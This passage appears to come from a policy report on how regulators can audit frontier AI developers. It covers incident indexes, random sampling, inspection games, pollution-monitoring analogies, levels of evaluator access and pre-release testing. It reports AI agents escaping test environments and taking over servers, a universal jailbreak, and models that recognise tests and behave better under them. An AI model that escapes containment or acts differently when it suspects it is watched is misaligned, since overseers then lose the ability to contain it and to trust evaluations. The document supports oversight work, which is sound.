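The requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen gave a breakdown on 9 October in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*: about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 about copyright and training data. Euractiv and the note on Mondaq give more than 30 for copyright alone, which is hard to reconcile with her figures. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. She had told Euractiv in August that some developers received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months.

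The safety questions covered several topics:

- how developers protect their models, both physically and against hacking, so that neither people nor an AI can steal them,
- how much access they give to outside evaluators,
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside,
- how they monitor the use of a model once it is available to the public.

The Commission also enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work. Virkkunen said the models had become so advanced that evaluating them required great expertise and enough time.

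By this description, the question about monitoring would have missed the gap that mattered in July, because it concerned models that the public can use, not research environments. The questions about security came closer. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the EU's scientific panel on 9 October that these included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. If the office worded the question that way, a developer could simply answer yes. A request for every known escape since January, with the date and how staff discovered it, would be harder to answer with a general assurance. The letters may well have been more exacting than the public descriptions of them. Mätzler, whose clients had to deal with the requests, writes that they were less simple than their title suggests, and that developers of models with systemic risk received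 extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

The office reportedly sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. According to Punto Informatico, it acted on the advice of the scientific panel. But when Virkkunen opened the panel's special meeting on 9 October, she said the requests had already been sent, so that meeting can't have prompted them. The topics she listed match those of the August requests, which suggests that the October reports mostly described the same requests and added the names of two recipients.

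The Commission can keep investigating without opening formal proceedings. It has published neither the companies' answers nor its view of them, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the requests revealed anything new. Reading the answers properly will also take time. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in June. If ten companies each send several thousand pages, those 40 will have to choose which parts to check and take the rest on trust.

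Developers send their documents through EU SEND, a secure platform that, according to the European Commission, ensures the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of what they share. The office can therefore be confident that a file came from the company and that nobody altered it on the way, but it can't tell whether the company left out other files.

### What California's subpoenas produced

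California used subpoenas, which are legally binding orders to produce evidence, to demand details of particular incidents. On 16 November 2026 its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, complaining among other things about how little the subpoenas produced.

In his complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "continues to stonewall". He says the company responded with some publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that summarised selected security incidents. He also says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control, all of which happened during testing.

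These allegations are untested. Bonta makes them "on information and belief", meaning he believes them but doesn't claim first-hand knowledge. OpenAI had not answered them in court when Johnson reported the lawsuit that day, and his article contains no reply to his request for comment. OpenAI may have had defensible reasons to hold back. Some files probably describe weaknesses that other companies have not yet fixed in their systems, and others may contain legal advice, which a company normally doesn't have to disclose. A company determined to hide everything would also have been unlikely to volunteer a figure as high as 80.

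Bonta relies on two general laws. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, roughly a condition that endangers or obstructs the community. He is asking for civil penalties, an injunction, and an order to remove the danger. The title page of the complaint doesn't cite SB 53, although section 17200 often lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other laws.

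Under section 17200, a vague safety claim can create legal trouble for the company that made it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances that it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. To decide whether those assurances were misleading, a court would need to know how much of the agents' work anyone was overseeing and what happened after the alerts. A regulator checking the claim would need much the same records. The lawsuit gives the state a way to get them, though it can take years. Each side in a civil case can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal.

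If OpenAI has counted more than 80 incidents, someone there must have a list or be able to make one, and a few dozen messages about selected incidents can't be the whole record. A regulator should therefore ask for a count before it asks for the files. It should also ask for a numbered index with one line per incident, giving the date, the model, who noticed and how long the incident lasted. An index reveals much less about other companies' weaknesses than full reports do, so the developer has fewer grounds for refusing it.

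The regulator also has to ask what the company counted. "Losing control" could mean any breach of a test environment, however brief, or only those in which agents reached somebody else's computers. The July attack, which involved hundreds of agents, might count as one incident or as many. Without the definition, nobody can tell whether 80 is high or compare it with a figure from Anthropic.

### Sampling a list

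With an index, the regulator can check a random sample instead of reading every file. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer hands over an index of 20,000 alerts and that staff mishandled 1% of them. Each record picked at random has a 99% chance of being in order, so the chance that 299 are all in order is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A random sample of 299 therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one mishandled alert.

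The length of the list hardly affects the sample size needed, as long as the list is much longer than the sample. A list of 200,000 alerts still requires 299 records, while a list of only 1,000 requires about 260. At 20 minutes per record, checking 299 takes one person about 100 hours, which is manageable even for a small regulator. Rarer faults require much larger samples. To have the same chance of catching a fault that affects one record in a thousand, the regulator needs almost 3,000 records.

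Sampling is a good way to check habits, but it can easily miss a single important event. If only one of the 20,000 alerts mattered, like OpenAI's alert of 27 June, a sample of 299 would have a 1.5% chance of including it. The regulator should read every record in the most dangerous category, perhaps all the alerts from hacking evaluations that staff closed without action, and sample the rest. It also needs people who can recognise a mishandled alert, because a reader who knew nothing about the agents' message board might have found the decision of 27 June reasonable.

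The regulator has to draw the sample of files itself, and only after the developer has handed over the list of files. Otherwise the developer could choose its best files, or tidy up the ones it knew the regulator would read. The regulator should also set a short deadline for receiving the files, since a week leaves time to rewrite them. Tamper-evident logs would make such rewriting easier to detect.

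A regulator that samples from the index the developer supplied cannot find an incident that is missing from it, even by reading all 20,000 records. A developer that mishandled 200 alerts and deleted them from the index would get a perfect result.

Financial auditors also have to test whether records are complete. They check that recorded sales are real by tracing entries in the company's books to delivery notes, and they look for missing sales by working in the other direction, from delivery notes to the books. A regulator can likewise start from traces that incidents leave elsewhere and look for each incident in the developer's index. These traces might be notices that the legal department sent to other companies, passwords that the security team had to replace, complaints from website owners, or the logs of a victim like Hugging Face. Gaps in the numbering of incident files can also indicate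 missing files. The regulator can also require a senior manager to sign an attestation that the index is complete. The attestation doesn't prove completeness, but it will probably prompt the manager to ask questions before signing.

### Estimating what the list leaves out

If outsiders have compiled their own list, the regulator can also estimate how many incidents are on neither list. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

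Suppose a developer lists 60 incidents and outsiders, such as affected firms and independent researchers, list 20. Twelve incidents appear on both lists, so the developer's list contains 60% of the outsiders' incidents. If the outsiders' incidents are typical of all incidents, the developer's list also contains about 60% of the total, which would be about 100 (60 / 0.6). The two lists together contain 68 different incidents (60 + 20 − 12), so about 32 are on neither.

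The estimate is rough because the lists are so short. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 70 to 125, so the developer and the outsiders may together have listed nearly everything, or little more than half. Mistakes in matching add to the uncertainty. If the regulator failed to match two of the 12 shared incidents, the estimate would rise to 120. This mistake is easy to make with agents because the two sides may count differently. In a case like that of the German wiki, the developer might record one incident, or one for each training run, while the website's owner counts every day of trouble.

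The method also assumes that being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other, which is often false. Dramatic incidents attract attention inside and outside the company, so they tend to be on both lists. Companies and their victims also tell each other about incidents, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July. Both effects increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. But if a developer mainly records escapes that its monitors caught early, while outsiders notice the ones the monitors missed, there will be little overlap and the estimate will be too high.

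Some incidents cannot appear on the outsiders' list. No outsider could have seen the agents take over OpenAI's own server in early July. Suppose a developer had 100 incidents that were visible from outside and another 100 that never left its own network. Comparing two lists of the visible incidents would give an estimate of about 100, with no sign that it had missed the other 100. To find incidents that stay inside the network, the regulator needs a second source within the company, such as the security team's records, to compare with the research team's.

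The estimate fails worst when the developer knows which incidents the outsiders have found. It can include all 20 of them in its own list of 60 and leave out any others it likes. The estimate is then 60 × 20 / 20 = 60, so the list looks complete. The regulator can prevent this only by collecting the outsiders' reports first and keeping them secret until the developer has handed over its list. It is largely too late to do this for the summer of 2026, because newspapers have already reported the best-known incidents.

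## Deciding when to inspect and how much detection is enough

No regulator has the staff to check every record all the time, so it has to decide how often to look. The economist Gary Becker supplied a starting point in 1968. As Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Becker treated breaking the law as a calculation, in which a rational offender weighs the gain against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. On this view, a developer that cares only about money will comply if

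detection probability × penalty ≥ gain from the violation.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer could earn an extra €150 million by skipping some safety tests and launching a model early. If its turnover is €20 billion, the EU can fine it up to €600 million. At the maximum fine, a 25% chance of detection (150 / 600) is enough to make the violation unprofitable. Under California's cap of $1 million per violation, no chance of detection is enough for a single violation, because the fine would be less than 1% of the gain even if detection were certain. The state would have to prove well over a hundred separate violations to change the result.

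The 25% figure holds only if the Commission imposes the maximum fine every time it finds a violation. If the developer expects a fine of €200 million, the required probability of detection rises to 75%. It rises further if some cases fail in court or the Commission can't show negligence. If only half of the detected violations led to that €200 million fine, even certain detection would not deter the developer.

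The condition also leaves out other consequences that deter violations, such as losing customers, paying damages to victims or having to obey a court order. If the regulator made the developer withdraw the model and the developer lost the €150 million as a result, the threshold would fall to 20% (150 / 750). If exposure instead cost the company €300 million in lost business and damages on top of the €600 million fine, the threshold would be about 17% (150 / 900). Where the cap is $1 million, these other consequences provide nearly all the deterrence. The injunction that California's Attorney General is seeking against OpenAI could cost the company far more than the civil penalties.

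Reputation is a less reliable deterrent than it seems because someone other than the developer may bear the damage. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to competing firms, which bear the losses when the model makes a mistake. The developer has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer model. But it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole, because it doesn't capture the full benefit. The analysis covers everyday failures such as toxic output and bad advice, so it provides little evidence about an escape from a research environment, where no customer was using the model.

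### Why higher fines can lead to fewer inspections

Threatening fines costs less than employing inspectors, so Becker's analysis favours the highest possible penalty and the least possible effort on detection, according to a summary by Dominic Spengler of the University of York. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, objected that this treats the police like the weather, which doesn't respond to what people do. Police officers do respond, because they have less reason to patrol a road where nobody speeds.

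The same is true of a regulator and a developer, whose choices Tsebelis's framework would treat as a game. In the table below, the developer's payoffs are in millions of euros. A developer that violates the rules and is inspected keeps its gain of 150 but pays a fine of 600. The regulator's payoffs are on a separate scale that combines staff time and harm to the public. An inspection lowers its payoff by 2, and a missed violation lowers it by 20. For simplicity, an inspection always finds a violation in time to prevent the harm.

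| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer violates** | Developer −450, regulator −2 | Developer +150, regulator −20 |
| **Developer complies** | Developer 0, regulator −2 | Developer 0, regulator 0 |

Neither side can settle on one choice. If the regulator always inspects, the developer complies, so the inspections are a waste and the regulator stops. The developer then starts violating the rules, the regulator goes back to inspecting, and so on. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, each side chooses at random with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

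Let *q* be the probability of an inspection. The developer is indifferent between violating and complying when 150 × (1 − *q*) − 450 × *q* = 0, which gives *q* = 25%, the same figure as in the deterrence condition. The regulator loses 2 if it inspects, whatever the developer does. If it doesn't inspect, its expected loss is 20 times the probability of a violation. These losses are equal when that probability is 10%. So the regulator inspects a quarter of the time and the developer violates the rules a tenth of the time.

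Now suppose parliament doubles the fine to €1.2 billion. The developer becomes indifferent at an inspection probability of 12.5%, so inspections halve. Violations stay at 10%, because that figure depends only on the regulator's costs, not on the fine. Tsebelis proves this for any payoffs with the same pattern of preferences. He accepts that violations may fall at first when penalties rise, but then inspectors find fewer violations and inspect less, and violations rise again.

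In this game, the way to reduce violations is to change the regulator's payoffs. Violations would fall to 5% if an inspection cost 1 instead of 2, or if the regulator cared twice as much about a missed violation. A rule that made developers keep logs in a standard, searchable form might therefore reduce violations more than a higher cap on fines, because it would make each inspection cheaper.

How far this applies to real regulators is disputed. *Does Punishment Matter?*, which rebuilds Tsebelis's game using mainly British findings on crime, concludes that severity may affect offending, although less reliably than incentives for people who obey the law. Agarwal and colleagues, who study the training of AI models rather than the regulation of companies, found the same pattern as Tsebelis in a game between a model that answers questions and another that audits the answers. They also found that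 the players generally don't settle into the mixed equilibrium. A regulator and a developer might likewise swing between strict and lax periods. Regulators' budgets also change slowly, so a higher fine could deter violations for several years before regulators cut back on inspections.

### Committing to a random schedule

The problem disappears if the regulator announces a strategy in advance and has to stick to it, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. Suppose the regulator commits to a 26% chance of an inspection every month, even if the developer's record is clean. A violation would now lose the developer €6 million on average (150 − 0.26 × 600), so it complies. The regulator is also better off, with an average cost of about 0.5 a month, compared with 2 in the mixed equilibrium.

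Commitment also makes higher fines useful again. With a fine of €1.2 billion, the regulator could commit to a 13% chance of inspection and get the same compliance with half the visits. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves more generally that higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help an auditor who fixes the audit probabilities beforehand.

Such a commitment is hard to keep because inspecting a compliant company looks pointless. After two years without a violation, a finance ministry will ask why the inspectors keep going back. The regulator could make the inspections harder to stop by publishing the inspection probability, obtaining a budget for several years, and having an outside body choose the dates at random. The AI Office also needs legal grounds for random checks. It can test a model for compliance only if the documents were insufficient,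 so it probably can't commit to testing models at random. It has more freedom to request information on random dates, since the requests only have to be for assessing compliance.

A fixed number of random inspections is weaker than it seems. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who must spread a limited number of inspections over a longer series of periods, while the other side can count the visits. Suppose a regulator has three inspections for twelve months, an average chance of 25% a month. With the payoffs used above, von Stengel's formula gives only about an 18% chance of inspection in the first month, because the regulator must keep some visits in reserve. Even then, the developer can expect to make about €45 million from a violation. If the regulator commits to the schedule, the developer obeys the law while inspections remain and breaks it once they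 are used up.

A separate draw each month avoids this, because the developer faces the same chance of inspection in December as in January. However, it makes the regulator's workload unpredictable. With a 25% chance each month, the regulator would carry out three inspections a year on average, but four or more in about 35% of years.

Real inspections also miss violations. If an inspection finds a violation only half the time, the regulator has to inspect in at least half of all months to reach a detection probability of 25%. If inspections find fewer than a quarter of violations, even monthly visits are too few to reach it. Better questions and better-trained inspectors may then help more than extra visits.

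### Choosing which reports to check

A regulator can use the contents of the reports it receives to decide which ones to check. Economists call this costly state verification. The usual example is a lender who examines a borrower's books only when the borrower claims to be unable to repay in full. Das and colleagues mention an American welfare programme that requires applicants to have less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency can't verify every claim, so it must decide which ones to audit, and applicants consider this when deciding whether to lie.

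A regulator should check a report more often the more a developer would gain by falsifying it. Suppose developers must classify each new model. A "low risk" model can go on sale at once, which is worth €150 million. A "medium risk" model needs two months of extra safeguards, which reduces its value to €60 million, and a "high risk" model can't go on sale at all. The fine for a false report is €600 million. To deter a developer from disguising a high-risk model, the regulator has to check slightly more than 25% of the "low risk" reports (150 / 600) and 10% of the "medium risk" reports (60 / 600). It doesn't need to check the "high risk" reports, because developers gain nothing by exaggerating the danger. If ten reports of each kind arrive, this takes about 3.5 checks on average, compared with 7.5 if the regulator checked a quarter of all the reports.

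A regulator should follow up when a company admits to an escape, but it should also check claims of "no incidents this quarter" often. In practice it is tempted to look hardest at the company that has just made an admission, and if only bad news attracts attention, a company is better off sending good news. The regulator also has to count silence as a report, or a developer could avoid checks by sending nothing. California's quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments would suit this approach well if the state could demand the assessments behind them.

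Das and colleagues also show that, under certain assumptions, an auditor who fixes the probabilities in advance does as well as one who adjusts them after seeing all the reports. One assumption is that so many people report that no single report affects the overall picture, which isn't true with only about ten leading developers. If nine report that agents have escaped from test environments and the tenth reports no escapes, the regulator has good reason to visit the tenth.

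### Evidence from polluters

Environmental inspectors have dealt with these problems for decades. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure particles in the air only every sixth day, and it publishes each year's dates in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite readings to compare the air around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. The satellite passed over every day, so its readings didn't depend on the monitors.

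Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days, which is about the size of the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had been good. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared where a monitor that ran every six days closed, so the weather or some other six-day cycle is unlikely to explain it.

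Local governments seem to have played a part, because they face penalties if a county exceeds the limit. Zou found that 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks residents to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running. The gaps were larger in places with many makers of wood products, who often run their plants below full capacity and so can presumably cut back for a day without much trouble.

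The EPA saved money with this schedule, since a site cost about $21,000 a year with measurements every sixth day and $41,000 with daily ones. But the EPA Office of Inspector General (2025), the agency's own watchdog, has since concluded that intermittent monitoring led to underreported pollution. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026), soot rose by about 9% when monitors that measure every third day were off, and by about 4% when daily monitors went down. The 4% is harder to interpret than Zou's results, because daily monitors have no scheduled days off, and whatever stopped a monitor, such as a wildfire or a power cut, might also have made the air worse.

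More inspections don't necessarily improve compliance much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which researchers worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate for one group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and the researchers suspect that the random visits were poorly targeted.

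When the Indian regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to pollute most. Duflo and colleagues found that it might inspect these plants ten times a year, while half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year. In their simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted. Better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

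This is compatible with the case for random schedules, because the Indian experiment is about whom to inspect and the game theory is about when. A regulator can use what it knows to choose companies or teams and still pick the dates at random.

The evidence on surprise itself is weaker because it comes from a simulation, not real companies. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a number in each of 12 rounds and wants to overstate it by five percentage points. An auditor checks four random rounds. If the company knows which ones, it tells the truth in those and overstates the rest, so the auditor never notices. If the draw stays secret, the auditor takes until about the second round, on average, to catch a company that always overstates, and until about the third to catch one that tries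 to guess which rounds will be checked.

These results follow almost directly from how Burnat and Davidson built the simulation, in which the auditor always sees the true number. They don't show how often real companies behave like this, but they make clear that a random schedule is no better than a fixed one if the company learns the dates.

Secrecy doesn't prevent another trick in the simulation, in which the company bases its number on 100 records instead of 1,000. This widens the margin of error from about three percentage points to ten, so an overstatement of five points passes every check, on any date. A minimum sample size solves this but also raises false alarms about companies that really have few records. A regulator that asks a developer for its monitor's miss rate should therefore set the number of planted tests itself.

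### How far this applies to AI developers

Zou's result depends on polluters being able to behave well easily for one day. Developers can do the same with some safety practices. They can put extra staff on night duty, switch on a monitor for the research environment, or delay a risky hacking evaluation until the inspectors have left. Announced visits are a poor way to check these practices. Announcing a visit does less damage when inspectors are checking test records or network design, because it is much harder to produce months of missing results or rebuild a badly designed network in a day.

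The pressure to cheat probably also rises near a threshold, as it did in the counties close to the limit. In a safety framework, that threshold would be the point at which a model's test results require stronger safeguards or a delay. The regulator should check more often when a developer's recent results are close to that point.

Unlike a factory, a model may also recognise that it is being tested, and a surprise visit doesn't prevent this if the test looks artificial.

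The lesson from India applies more to choosing which teams, environments and training runs to inspect within a company than to choosing which companies to inspect. Only about ten developers have the most advanced models, so the regulator can inspect all of them every year. After July 2026, hacking evaluations are an obvious target. But an inspector who looked only at those would miss the next problem if it started elsewhere, so some visits should go to places that nobody suspects.

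Zou could measure the gap only because satellite data, which the polluters didn't control, covered the unmonitored days. The most important thing AI regulators lack is a similar independent source, because almost all the data on a developer's internal work come from the developer. A rule in the Acid Rain Program, an American scheme that limits power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions, could be a partial substitute. In an interview with the magazine Resources, Zou explained that if a plant provides too little data, the EPA replaces the missing readings with the plant's highest recent value. Plants therefore have a strong reason to keep their monitors running, and they rarely miss readings. An AI regulator could similarly assume the worst about agent activity that the developer failed to log, for example by counting every unlogged hour as an hour without monitoring.

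### Adding up several sources of detection

A regulator rarely relies on inspections alone. Suppose that requests for records have a 30% chance of revealing a particular violation, an auditor has a 20% chance, and reports from outsiders have a 40% chance. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.336, so at least one has about a 66% chance of finding it.

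The three ways of detecting violations may not be independent. The auditor and the staff who answer the requests both read the developer's logs, and outsiders may need them too, as Hugging Face did in July. If all three depend on the same logs, they may find and miss the same violations. In the worst case, the requests and the auditor reveal nothing that outsiders haven't already reported, and the total is only 40%.

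The difference can decide whether a company complies. If the developer in the earlier example expects a fine of €300 million, the required detection probability is 50% (150 / 300), so a total of 66% would deter it but 40% would not. A regulator that multiplied the figures would get 66% and believe it had a comfortable margin, even if the true total were 40%.

A case in between shows where to spend additional money. Suppose the developer logs only half of its violations. The three channels have detection chances of 60%, 40% and 80% for logged violations and zero for the rest. Averaged over all violations, these are the same 30%, 20% and 40% as before, but the combined chance of detection is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2), or about 48%. Adding more readers of the same logs could never raise it above 50%. A new channel that didn't depend on the logs would raise it to about 58%, even if it found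 only 20% of violations.

The combined chance of detection can also be higher than the independent figure if each channel is good at finding violations that the others miss. It could then reach 90%, the sum of the three channels' individual rates. The regulator should therefore prefer channels that fail for different reasons to channels that merely have high detection rates. After each known incident, it can test for this by listing which channels detected the incident and which could have detected it if the logs had been missing.

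### Timing inspections when models change within weeks

Suppose a regulator can carry out about four inspections a year, and a developer breaks a rule for three weeks, for example by running agents without monitoring until a deadline passes.

| Schedule | Chance of a visit during the three weeks | If the developer plans around the schedule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, every 13 weeks | 23% | 0% | The developer knows when it is safe to break the rule |
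| Random, with a 1 in 13 chance each week | 21% | 21% | Long gaps between visits can happen by chance |
| Event-triggered, after a launch, incident or major change | High if the violation involves an event that the regulator sees; otherwise close to 0% | Close to 0% if the developer can hide or avoid the event | The regulator depends on someone to tell it about the event |

Randomizing inspections reduces detection very little if the developer isn't tracking them, and increases it a lot if it is. But a 21% chance of detection is below the 25% needed for deterrence, even with the maximum fine. Visits are almost useless for catching shorter episodes. The agents' recorded activity inside Hugging Face lasted five days, and a weekly draw with a 1 in 13 chance of inspection would have given at most two chances to send an inspector to OpenAI in that time.

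Logs solve much of this problem, because an inspector can use them to examine weeks that have already passed. The regulator can wait until the end of a quarter, pick two of the 13 weeks at random and demand the full records for those weeks at short notice, without making a surprise visit. Because the weeks are chosen only after they have passed, the developer can't behave well in those weeks alone. Checking two weeks in 13 would still miss many brief violations, but examining records takes less work than inspecting premises, so the regulator can check more weeks.

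The developer has to keep the logs for longer than the longest gap between inspections. If the chance of an inspection each week is 1 in 13, there is a 12.5% chance that 26 weeks pass without one, so six months of logs would not always be enough. The chance of a year without an inspection is under 2%. A regulator could also set a maximum gap and still keep the dates secret.

Records from past weeks don't help a regulator assess a model that has replaced the one it examined. If a developer changes its model or its monitoring every four weeks, quarterly inspections cover about one version in three. Checks triggered by each change are better suited to this, but 13 changes a year at each of ten developers would mean 130 inspections a year, probably too many for an AI safety unit of about 40 people.

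The regulator could examine all the major changes and leave most of the minor ones alone, but it should check a random share of the minor ones. The developer decides which changes to call minor, and it has a strong incentive to apply the label too broadly if doing so avoids an inspection. Like the "low risk" report, "minor change" is a claim that saves the company money.

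## Checking models and logs by technical means from outside

Most of the records discussed so far are documents that the developer wrote about itself. A regulator can also test the model directly and use mathematics and special hardware to check that nobody has altered the records.

### What each level of access reveals

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access covers all its internals, including its activations (the numbers the model computes while it works on a request), and lets testers retrain it. Brundage and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access to training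 data, source code, logs and similar material.

| What the tester can reach | What it shows about the model | What it shows about the developer's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product treats an ordinary user, with all safeguards on | Whether the safeguards that the developer advertises are in force |
| Version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Whether published results on dangerous abilities hold up |
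| Weights and activations | Rare or hidden behaviour, and signs that the model recognises tests | Whether the developer's own tests missed something |
| Training records | What the model learned from, including any test questions | Which tests the developer ran, when, and on which earlier versions |

If a chatbot refuses to write an attack program, a tester at the public interface can't tell whether the model could have written it. Developers can give testers a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse, and switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and answers. Testers still have only black-box access, but they can get much closer to the limit of what the model can do.

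Grey-box access helps testers detect rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in a million attempts, a tester who can only read its answers needs about three million attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the tester can also see the model's probabilities, they can calculate the chance of that answer directly, provided they know which answer to look for.

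With white-box access, testers can look for behaviour that no ordinary request would trigger, such as a response to a secret phrase. They can also retrain the model briefly to see whether it had a hidden dangerous ability. But someone could use this access to copy the model or work out how the company built it. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting testers work through a controlled interface.

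In practice, outsiders have had much less access. According to Brundage and colleagues, the deepest so far has consisted of black-box testing, a few internal documents, chains of thought, helpful-only versions of models, one staff interview and private attestations. Charnock and colleagues give an example of an attestation in which OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but METR couldn't check this.

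Testers also get little time. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got four, and reduced the scope of its work. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they find mainly the obvious problems.

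### What a reproduced result proves

A regulator can repeat a test that the developer has published. Suppose a developer reports that its model tried to leave a test environment in 10 of 1,000 runs, and the regulator gets 30 in 1,000. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in only about one of every 700 comparisons, so something else probably differed between the two tests.

A regulator's results can differ from a developer's without the developer being dishonest. The regulator may have given the model better tools, or counted half-hearted attempts that the developer ignored. Developers also make mistakes. OpenAI published a safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), with the model on 3 September, then corrected its results on a set of health questions 19 days later because it had misconfigured the test. The company also warns in the report that its figures for older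 models may come from later versions of those models and so may not match the figures published at launch. Before drawing conclusions, the regulator needs the exact model version, settings, tools and scoring rules.

If the regulator reruns a developer's test and gets the same result, it has confirmed only that result. It still needs dated records to find out whether the developer ran the test before or after deciding to release the model, and whether it ran five other tests and published the best. The regulator learns more about the developer when a test contradicts a specific claim. For example, if a company says its safeguards block all serious hacking requests and a tester gets past them in an afternoon, the claim was wrong, and the company's own testing was too weak to reveal that.

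### When the tested model is not the one in use

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the British institute found a universal jailbreak in a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. A universal jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's safeguards in general. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration before the launch, so the public had to take OpenAI's word that the released version was fixed.

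Such changes are normal, because a developer is supposed to fix what testers find. Longer tests are more thorough but leave more time for changes. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly during the 20 business days, in which case the results describe a version that no longer exists.

A test before release also comes too late for anything the model did inside the company. The prototype behind most of the damage in July would never have reached such a test, because OpenAI didn't plan to release it. OpenAI has since introduced tests that a model of Astra's class must pass before staff can use it widely. To check these tests, a regulator would have to know that a new internal model existed, but pre-release testing by agreement normally starts when the company invites someone.

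### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

Car regulators learned that a product can pass an official test and behave differently outside it. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars, two Volkswagens and a BMW, and drove them on American roads. Both Volkswagens met the American limit for nitrogen oxides in a laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, depending on the route. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

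The Volkswagens' software detected the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the length of the drive. It turned the emission controls fully on only when those signs matched a test. About 482,000 cars in the US and about 11 million worldwide had this software.

The road figures showed that something was wrong, but not what. After the researchers published them in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars for an update that achieved little. It admitted to the software in September 2015 because American regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models for sale until it explained the figures.

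The equivalent of a road test for an AI model is a check on how it behaves during ordinary work. OpenAI did something similar for Astra, using more than 54,000 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. A regulator could ask for the same exercise with tasks it chooses, but it would need the developer's help, because outsiders can't get access to an internal prototype the way they can buy a car.

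### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Evaluation awareness alone therefore isn't evidence that a developer has cheated.

According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that frontier models can tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. Given one of each, the best model they tried would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Later models may well do better.

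It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to make it less inclined to say that it was being tested. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more often in scenarios designed to tempt it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies with conflicting findings. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness had little effect on the answers of several models with public weights, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one such model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests. The effect seems to depend on the model and the test, so a regulator can't apply a standard correction to test results.

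Tests can greatly understate misbehaviour if a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model suspects a test in 60% of runs and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the others. The test would show misbehaviour in 2% of runs (0.4 × 5%), but the rate in real use would be 5% if the model never suspected a test there.

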